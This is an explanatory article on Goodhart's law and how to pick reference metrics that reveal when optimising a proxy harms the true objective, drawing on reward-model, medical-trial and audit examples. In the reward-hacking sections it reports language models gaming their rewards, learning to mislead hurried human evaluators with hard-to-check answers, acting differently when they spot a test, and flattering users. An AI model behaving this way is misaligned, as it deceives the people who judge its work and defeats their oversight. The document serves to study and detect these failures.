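# Choosing metrics that show when optimising a proxy has begun to damage the true objective

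## Proxies, true objectives and over-optimisation

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the true objective, which is what they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and a news site may use clicks for how much its readers get out of an article. If people only record the proxy, a rough match with the true objective may be good enough. Problems start when they try to maximise the proxy, because some ways of raising it do nothing for the true objective and others damage it. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls.

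Much of the recent research comes from machine learning, where a program repeatedly adjusts itself to raise a numerical score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this works for large language models. Developers cannot directly observe the quality they want in answers, so training raises a score built from human annotations, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Later, the proxy score keeps improving steadily, but the model can learn to look good under evaluation without giving the developers what they wanted. According to the survey, this rarely resembles a total collapse.

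### Terms

Optimisation pressure is how far someone has pushed a system from its starting point toward high proxy scores. An editor who chooses headlines by clicks applies much more pressure when picking from ten thousand headlines than from two. The baseline is the system before anyone optimised the proxy, and gains and harms are measured from there. In machine learning, the baseline is often a policy, which is a rule a program uses to choose its actions. To check the proxy, people need a reference measure, which is the best measurement of the true objective that they can get and keep out of the optimisation.

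A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the system affects, whether or not the proxy accounts for them. When there are several stakeholders, the Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which none can gain without another losing. At any outcome off the frontier, some change would help one stakeholder without harming the others. An outcome on the frontier can still be unfair, and may even leave one stakeholder with nothing.

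### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which people now apply to any proxy that is being optimised.

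The law covers several different processes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the true objective plus some noise, so picking high proxy values also picks lucky noise. The candidate with the best score out of a thousand is probably good, and probably also had a good day.
- **Extremal.** Extreme proxy values occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so its readings stop tracking storm damage as they did before.
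- **Causal.** Acting on the system changes the link between proxy and goal. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow that wind enough to spoil the forecast behind the plan.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with goals of their own respond to the proxy. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

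The difference matters for reading metrics, because regressional Goodhart in its simplest form cannot make the true objective fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a true value X and independent noise Z, both normally distributed, with proxy X + Z. At a proxy value p, the expected true value is

E[X | p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

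If the noise varies as much as the true value does, each extra point on the proxy brings only half a point of true value, but more optimisation still helps. A true objective that falls under further optimisation therefore suggests some other mechanism or less well-behaved noise.

### No, benign, weak and strong Goodhart

The four mechanisms describe causes. Choosing a metric also requires names for outcomes, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish no, benign, weak and strong Goodhart. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true objective and ξ is the discrepancy between the two.

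We need a little more notation for a working version of the four cases. Among options whose proxy value M is at least m, let g(m) be the average of G and ρ(m) the correlation between M and G. Let g₀ be the average of G over all options, and G* the best value G can take, which may be infinite. Raising m corresponds to raising the optimisation pressure.

| Case | In words | In symbols, as m grows |
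|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The true objective improves toward its best value, and the proxy continues to track it | g(m) → G*, and ρ(m) stays clear of 0 |
| Benign | The true objective improves toward its best value, though the correlation fades | g(m) → G*, and ρ(m) → 0 |
| Weak | The true objective ends up short of its best value, but no lower than at the start | g₀ ≤ lim g(m) < G* |
| Strong | The true objective ends up lower than at the start | lim g(m) < g₀ |

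In the benign case, the correlation can vanish while optimisation still works. The normal distributions in the formula above are an example. The very highest scorers have similar proxy values, which leaves little variation to correlate with the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the correlation in the top slice then goes to zero, though extremely slowly. The average true value in that slice still continues to rise.

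They also give an example of weak Goodhart in which G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution. Past a certain threshold, the correlation is exactly zero and the average of G stays constant, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. Which case applies depends heavily on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart differently from the later paper. For them, weak means a correlation near zero among the top scorers, and strong means a negative one. If the true objective rises, peaks and then falls part of the way back to its starting level, their definition classes this as strong Goodhart, but the table above classes it as weak because the end point is still no worse than the start.

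### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation is usually drawn as a graph of the proxy and the true objective against optimisation pressure. At low pressure both rise, because the easy ways of raising the proxy mostly improve the true objective too. Once those run out, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective flattens, peaks and falls.

Gao and colleagues measured such curves for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" model to score answers in place of human judges. They trained the proxies, smaller scoring models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on labels from the gold model. They then optimised against the proxies in two ways: reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher score, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score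 first rose and later fell as optimisation pressure increased. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised answers drift away from the kind of answers the proxies were trained on. They acknowledge that the gold model might itself differ from what people want, and the curves would not show any damage resulting from that difference.

The curve is common, but it does not always appear. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of cases. In many of the others, it rose throughout. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled worlds and rewards, so it does not estimate the odds for a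 real system. The results do show that optimising an imperfect proxy hard does not always damage the true objective.

### Going too far, and doing harm

A fall in the true objective can be measured in two ways, which lead to different decisions. The drop from peak is the best true value reached during optimisation minus the final value. A positive drop shows that it would have been better to stop earlier. Harm against the baseline means that the final value is lower than the value before optimisation began, so optimising that strongly was worse than not optimising at all.

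One of the fitted curves in the language-model experiment makes the gap between them easy to see. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the initial one, α and β are positive constants, and R(0) = 0 is the baseline. This is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and comes back to zero at d = α/β, exactly twice as far out. Between those two distances each further step loses value, yet the model still beats the one that the researchers started with. Only beyond α/β is it worse than no optimisation at all. A metric that looks only for a fall would give the same warning in both regions.

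The true objective can also fall from the first step, in which case it is worse than the baseline without ever having peaked above it.

Reward hacking is the machine-learning term for scoring well on the proxy and badly on what the designer wanted. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it relative to a baseline. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than that base policy. One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well among ordinary drivers, but the optimised cars learned to block the on-ramps. Motorway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still. True reward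 fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,400.

The same proxy could still improve on the baseline. When the researchers penalised the cars for straying too far from the base policy, the best version reached about −1,150. So harm at full pressure is a reason to reject that degree of optimisation, but a gentler degree might still help. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar result in theory in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their assumptions, a very capable optimiser with a fixed, imperfect objective ends up far below the starting value. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the true objective can beat the starting value at some limited pressure. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't provide a method for finding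 them.

### Two ways for a metric to be wrong

A metric for over-optimisation can look fine even when the true objective has fallen or some stakeholder has lost out. This happened with average speed on the simulated motorway. It can also happen with other metrics, such as an average over everybody when the loss falls on a few.

A metric can also raise a false alarm, looking bad while the true objective is still improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, proposes a diagnostic that computes the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. A value near 1 counts as healthy, and a drift toward 0 or below counts as a sign of Goodhart's law. In the benign case, however, the correlation can drift toward 0 while more optimisation still helps, so a team relying on it would stop too early. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat correlation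 as only a first check.

A team that lowers its alarm threshold to catch more damage will usually get more false alarms. How much harm each error does depends on the setting. Stopping a headline test a week early does little harm, whereas missing a fault in the dosing of a medicine may do a great deal. Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the team wanted to know. A warning that the true objective has slipped from its peak is correct if the team is asking when to stop, but misleading if it is asking whether the system is worse than the one it replaced.

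### An example with three parties

To compare metrics it helps to run them on the same numbers. The following example is invented. A news site uses a program to decide which articles to show, and the choice affects readers (A), publishers (B) and the people whom the articles are about (C). Readers want articles that are worth their time. Publishers want an audience. The people in the articles want accuracy and some regard for their privacy. Call the utilities of the three groups a, b and c, where utility means how well things go for a group on a common scale. None can fall below 0, and together they must satisfy

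a² + b² + c² ≤ 1.

The limit represents everything scarce here, such as space on the page, readers' attention and editors' time. The outcomes where the left side equals 1 form the Pareto frontier, because from any of them one group can gain only if another loses.

The true objective is a + b + c. The site has good data on readers and publishers and hardly any on the people in the articles, so the program maximises the proxy a + b. Adding the utilities with equal weight is debatable, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

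The design follows Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their example of a content recommender, utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A limit on the sum of the squares of these four quantities represents scarcity, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. They also prove that if optimisation of an incomplete proxy settles at a final state, everything the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted quantity is above its minimum, the optimiser can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

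In the three-party example, the omitted quantity is c, and its lowest possible value is 0. The program passes through five points as optimisation pressure increases. Point 1 is the baseline, the site before anyone optimised the proxy, and point 5 has the highest proxy value the limit allows, up to rounding.

| Point | Readers (a) | Publishers (b) | People written about (c) | Proxy (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
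| 1 (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 1.41 |

The program's operators see only the last column. It rises at every step, by 0.30, 0.22, 0.08 and finally 0.01.

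## Choosing a reference measure for the true objective and keeping it independent

The news site's operators cannot tell from a rising proxy whether the true objective is rising too, so they need a reference measure to compare the proxy with. A good reference measure follows the true objective closely, and its errors differ from the proxy's.

A short calculation shows why the mistakes matter so much. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, as before, and the reference as R = G + ε, where ε is the reference's own error. Suppose that G, ξ and ε are jointly normal and that neither error depends on G. Among options with proxy value p, the average reading of the reference is then

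E[R | p] = E[R] + (p − E[M]) · (Var(G) + Cov(ε, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The covariance Cov(ε, ξ) is positive when the reference and the proxy tend to err in the same direction. If it is zero, the reference gives the true gain on average, and taking more readings averages out any noise. If it is positive, the reference overstates the gain, and more readings with the same bias do not correct this. When G and ξ have equal variance, the true gain is half a point for each extra proxy point. A reference with errors unrelated to the proxy's shows this gain, while one that makes exactly the proxy's errors shows a full point because it is identical to the proxy.

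The news site could easily choose a reference that leaves out the same people as the proxy. Suppose it hires a panel of readers who report their own utility, a, without error. Their ratings rise from 0.40 at the baseline to 0.707 at point 5, in step with the proxy, while the utility of the people written about falls from 0.55 at point 2 to 0 at point 5. A count of upheld complaints from people named in articles would be a much cruder measure, but it could reveal this loss.

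### Four kinds of reference measure

| Reference measure | Cost | Delay | Errors it may share with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger "gold" model | Low per answer | Seconds | Its own departures from what people want, which any proxy trained on its labels picks up |
| Expert judgement | High for every answer | Hours to weeks | Shortcuts that experts share with cheaper judges, such as trusting a confident tone |
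| Tasks with checkable answers | High to write, low to run | Seconds to minutes | Blindness to anything nobody wrote a check for |
| Delayed real outcomes | Often the highest | Months to years | Few, unless the same behaviour feeds both records |

A gold model is useful mainly in experiments. Gao and colleagues could measure the true objective at every stage of optimisation because they had defined it as the gold model's score. A team with a real product cannot do that. If it uses a larger model to judge the answers, that model is a second proxy, which may have learned from human ratings similar to those used for the first.

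Expert judgement is closer to what people want, provided that the experts have time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the verdict developers want, which usually takes several experts without a time limit, from the ratings they normally collect from individuals in a hurry. In QuALITY, a set of reading questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), three to five people without a time limit settle each correct answer. Repeating this process for every output during training would be far too expensive. Even hurried judgements take considerable time and money. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' own evaluations took 150 hours, and they paid up to $3 for a three-minute reading judgement and $9 for a ten-minute judgement of a program.

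For tasks with checkable answers, most of the work comes at the start, in writing the tests. APPS, a set of programming problems, has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program must pass them all to succeed. Once the tests exist, running them takes almost no effort. But many qualities are hard to write down as a check. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes essay-grading software, used in at least 22 US states, that grades mainly on sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well on it. Recent models also often identify a task as a likely test and may behave differently in use, which weakens references built from tests.

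Real outcomes avoid most of these problems, but they come late. If harm to the people in the articles takes two steps of optimisation to surface, the operators learn about the fall between points 2 and 3 when the program is already at point 5. Outcome records can also be flawed. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of which entries in medical records predict a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, which makes no medical sense. The data recorded strokes as billing codes, which patients received only after reaching a doctor and having the right tests, so the model had largely found people who use a lot of health care. A hospital that used such a code to check a proxy based on visits would be comparing two measures of health care use.

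### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medical researchers face long delays whenever the outcome is death or disability, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, their term for a proxy that changes sooner. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested one such surrogate against deaths.

By the 1980s, studies had found that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers (the ventricles) were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so doctors prescribed them widely, expecting fewer deaths. Maloney (1989), in the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking them.

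The trial began in 1987 and also included a third drug, moricizine. According to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*, 27 centres enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who averaged at least six extra beats an hour without symptoms. Most also had a weakened heart. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase by 30 March 1989, and a drug worked in 1,727 (75%). The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had which. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the proxy, extra beats, while taking a drug.

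In April 1989, a safety board independent of both the investigators and the manufacturers reviewed the deaths and had the encainide and flecainide arms stopped, before the final count was available.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Interim count: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
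| **Final count: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| of which from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| of which from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| of which from other causes | 3 | 5 |

The drugs had more than doubled the death rate over an average of ten months. Moricizine had shown no clear harm by then, so researchers continued to study it in a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both trials, reports that they also stopped the second one early, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

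Drug-company databases covering more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of the extra deaths, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). Many people with damaged hearts die anyway, so without a placebo group it is hard to see that some of them would have lived without the drugs. A wider set of health measures inside the trial would not have helped either. Only deaths differed between the groups, while fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both.

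It remained unclear why the drugs killed people. Maloney notes that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make a lethal rhythm more likely during a new heart attack. Statisticians call the general pattern the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is positively associated with the true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

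### Prentice's criteria

In the year of the interim results, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, requires that a test for "no treatment effect" on the surrogate must also be a valid test for "no treatment effect" on the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists as follows:

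1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

The last condition does most of the work. In Prentice's notation, with λ the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S the surrogate's history and Z the treatment group, it reads

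λ(t; S, Z) = λ(t; S).

Anyone who knows the surrogate learns nothing more about the outcome from knowing who had the treatment. A simpler version of this condition, for a proxy M and true objective G, is E[G | M, Z] = E[G | M], where Z records whether an output came from the baseline or the optimised system.

A correlation measured before optimisation can support only the third condition. At that stage every output comes from the baseline, so Z has a single value and nobody can test whether it matters. With the arrhythmia drugs, it did matter. Patients with more extra beats died more often, and the drugs reduced the beats. If the drugs had affected survival only by reducing the beats, fewer patients on them would have died. More died, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

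A team can run a rough version of the test on its own system by collecting outputs from before and after optimisation that have the same proxy score, mixing them, and rating them all with the reference measure. For the news site, these might be articles with equal click rates. If the articles chosen by the optimised program rate worse, the optimisation has changed something that click rate does not measure. The test works only where the two systems' proxy scores overlap, which becomes rarer as optimisation pressure increases.

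Checking the criteria requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. A study may also find no significant remaining effect simply because it is small. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline for clinical trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

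Many researchers therefore also compare whole trials, asking whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate had larger effects on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, observes that candidate surrogates usually do well in comparisons of individual patients but much less often in comparisons of trials. A team can make the same kind of comparison for a proxy by recording the gain in the proxy and the gain in the reference for each past round of optimisation. The team learns much more about its proxy from ten such rounds than from a million correlated data points from a single system.

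### When the evaluators are misled too

The arrhythmia trial had an unambiguous reference, patient deaths, which doctors can't be persuaded to misrecord. Human approval is easier to influence. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict human ratings, and the language model then learns to earn high predicted ratings. If developers check the result by asking people again, the proxy and the reference may have the same weaknesses.

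Wen and colleagues tested this on reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS, where they could establish correctness separately. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how their evaluators checked programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten.

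| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, but a developer who looked only at approval would have reported a clear success each time. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

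One pair of incorrect programs shows how the mistakes came about. The earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full tests, was neatly organised, and the evaluator found the fault. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The evaluator could not follow its tangled loops, so relied on a few hand-written tests, all of which the program passed.

The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more correct, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. This supports the explanation that the models had learned to exploit flaws in the evaluators' judgment because the training reward was flawed.

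Later work casts doubt on how far these results extend. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story the questions were about. The language model saw a truncated version, which in roughly 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. Neither the reward models nor the language model could learn much about which answers were correct, so they were left to learn which answers sounded correct. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also truncated.

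They re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as before. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations or re-run the other two settings. They do not dispute the general risk, which they say has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. The best-known example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

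The evaluators misjudged the answers in front of them, so the study still shows that approval can rise without a rise in correctness. It is a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect, or how large the effect is. The critique also matters to anyone who relies on judges, because a judge who cannot see the material needed to check an answer, or has no time to read it, can reward only plausibility. Giving a small random sample of the same answers to experts with full materials and no time limit will show how large that problem is.

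### Protecting the reference

A reference measure stays useful only while nobody optimises it. Most teams know to keep it out of the training data, but model selection is easier to overlook. A team that trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best reference score is also optimising that measure.

Suppose a team uses 250 questions as its reference, and every version of its model truly gets 50% right. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best score among ten versions will be about 5 points too high on average. Among a hundred versions, it will be about 8 points too high.

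The usual remedy is to keep two references. The team uses one freely to choose between versions and accepts that its scores will come to overstate performance on the true objective. It reserves the other for a few decisions fixed in advance, such as whether to release. Each use of the reserved reference reveals some information about it, so it helps to log every use and to report only whether the system passed, since people can try to raise an exact score. People who have read the reserved reference's questions should not then adjust the system.

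Even a carefully guarded reference set becomes less reliable over time, because questions leak and the world changes. A team can replace part of the set at regular intervals and run the old and new questions side by side for a while. If the system does markedly better on the old questions, and people find both equally hard, the difference is a fair estimate of how far the old set has become a target.

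Who collects the numbers also matters. In the 2000s, England set hospitals a four-hour target for emergency waiting times. Thomas and Uminsky report that 90% of patients were seen within that time according to official figures, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances or counted stretchers in corridors as beds. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they weren't being judged against the target.

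Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into a single score, because it is harder to game many at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. They also recommend collecting qualitative accounts from users and giving the people most affected a say. No one can list in advance everything that may go wrong, and people can raise problems in interviews that no metric yet covers. In the news-site example, a few conversations with people written about would probably uncover the missing c sooner than another year of click data.

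They support this advice with a collection of cases, not an experiment comparing one metric with many. Adding measures does little good if they all miss the same thing, as the non-fatal events did in the arrhythmia trial.

### Audits that publish their scoring rules

The reference measure cannot always be kept secret. Regulators enforcing the UK Online Safety Act and the EU Digital Services Act increasingly treat numerical scores as evidence that a platform is safe, and a platform that knows the scoring rule can optimise for it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that under one natural scoring rule, a platform can improve its score while harm stays the same.

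A harmful post can appear with different captions, thumbnails or wordings. Call each version a variant, and put variants with the same meaning in one class. A detector gives each variant v a score m(v) between 0 and 1, and the platform decides what share x(v) of its recommendations goes to each. The audit score and the true harm are

M(x) = Σ x(v) · m(v) and H(x) = Σ x(v) · h(v),

where h(v) is 1 for harmful variants and 0 for the rest.

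Suppose two variants in the same harmful class have detector scores of 0.95 and 0.15. A platform that recommends only the first has an audit score of 0.95. If it switches entirely to the second, its audit score drops to 0.15, while H remains 1. A platform can lower its audit score this way without changing H whenever two variants in a harmful class have different scores, which proves the result.

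The proposed repair gives every variant the highest score found anywhere in its class. Swapping one wording for another then changes nothing, and the platform can lower its score only by recommending less from high-scoring classes. Burnat and Davidson prove that this is the smallest correction that treats equivalent variants alike and never lowers a score. It also puts a ceiling on harm. If α is the lowest corrected score of any harmful class, then

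H(x) ≤ M(x) / α,

with M now computed from the corrected scores.

They tested both rules on an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful classes, with α = 0.85 and a maximum passing score of 0.20. Under direct scoring, a platform that maximised its own benefit passed with a score of 0.15 even though every recommendation was harmful. Under the repaired score, the harmful share fell to 7.4%, below the guaranteed ceiling of 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%. When the repaired score used the class average instead of the maximum, the harmful share was 14.6%. The repair reduced the platform's benefit from 0.82 to 0.67 on the study's scale. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the average harmful share was 100% with direct scoring and 11.6% with the repair.

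These catalogues are synthetic, and the guarantee depends on conditions that a real audit would have to establish. The detector must recognise at least one variant in every harmful class. If the highest score in some class is only 0.05, the ceiling becomes 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, which places no limit on a share that cannot exceed 1. The grouping must also be right for every variant. High average agreement among the people who label the posts is not enough, because a platform could send all its recommendations to one harmful post that the auditor had filed as harmless. The proof covers only variants that the published rules anticipate, so it does not cover a new kind of rewording that a platform invents.

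## Measuring how hard the proxy has been optimised

To plot the over-optimisation curve, the team needs a reference measure for the vertical axis and a measure of how far optimisation has gone for the horizontal axis. Training steps or days since launch are easy to record, but a single step can change one system a great deal and another hardly at all. Researchers therefore usually measure how far the system's behaviour has moved from the baseline.

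### KL divergence

The most common measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares how often the optimised policy π and the baseline policy π₀ produce each output x:

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

For each output of the optimised system, the ratio of its probability under that system to its probability under the baseline shows how many times more likely it has become. KL is the average of the logarithms of these ratios over the optimised system's outputs. This section uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two systems behave identically and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the optimised system does something the baseline never would.

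Suppose 10% of the articles on the news site had sensational headlines at the baseline, and the optimised program raises this to 50% without changing its choices within either group. The KL divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

OpenAI's post on measuring Goodhart's law interprets KL divergence using a simple case. If someone samples outputs from the baseline until one falls in a chosen set, and keeps that one, the KL divergence from the baseline is log(1/p), where p is the set's probability under the baseline. Accepting only the top 5% of outputs therefore gives a KL divergence of log 20, about 3 nats, and each halving of the accepted share adds 0.69 nats.

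### Best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, nobody has to estimate the KL from data. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume no ties. The rank u of a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

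KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under the new density. For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. It grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at about n = 60,000. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, so best-of-n is practical only for fairly mild optimisation.

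The formula overstates the KL when a model has few distinct answers. If the model gives one of two answers with equal probability, best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, and the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, instead of 3.2. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, therefore gives the formula as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes estimates that use the probability the original model gave to the chosen answer. These estimates suit multiple-choice questions and other tasks with short answers.

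Best-of-n also gives a cheap first look at the whole curve. A team draws N answers once, measures the true objective on each, and ranks them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best). The answer at rank k is the best of a random subset of size n with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the true scores with these weights estimates the best-of-n result for every n up to N, without new measurements. With four answers and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

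### Curves fitted to KL divergence

Gao and colleagues plotted their language-model curves against KL. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the policy they optimised usually had 1.2 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They rescaled gold scores to have a variance of 1 and an average of 0 under the initial policy.

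They fitted their curves to d, the square root of KL. For small changes in behaviour, KL grows with the square of the change, so d is closer to an ordinary distance. For best-of-n, the best fit was the parabola from the first section, R(d) = d(α − βd). For reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

with separate values of α and β for each method. These are empirical fits, not results derived from theory. The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement-learning form cannot hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

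The parabola peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is zero when α − β log d − β = 0, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd. The following coefficients are invented.

| | Best-of-n (α = 0.6, β = 0.1) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.45, β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = 3, KL = 9 | d ≈ 7.4, KL ≈ 55 |
| Gain at the peak | 0.90 | 1.11 |
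| Gain at KL = 9 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Back to the baseline | d = 6, KL = 36 | d ≈ 20, KL ≈ 403 |

A team that found the best-of-n peak at 9 nats and stopped reinforcement learning at the same point would lose almost a quarter of the available gain. In this example, best-of-n would return to the baseline only at an n of about 10¹⁶, which is too large to reach in practice.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, so KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against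 using KL to compare optimisation methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

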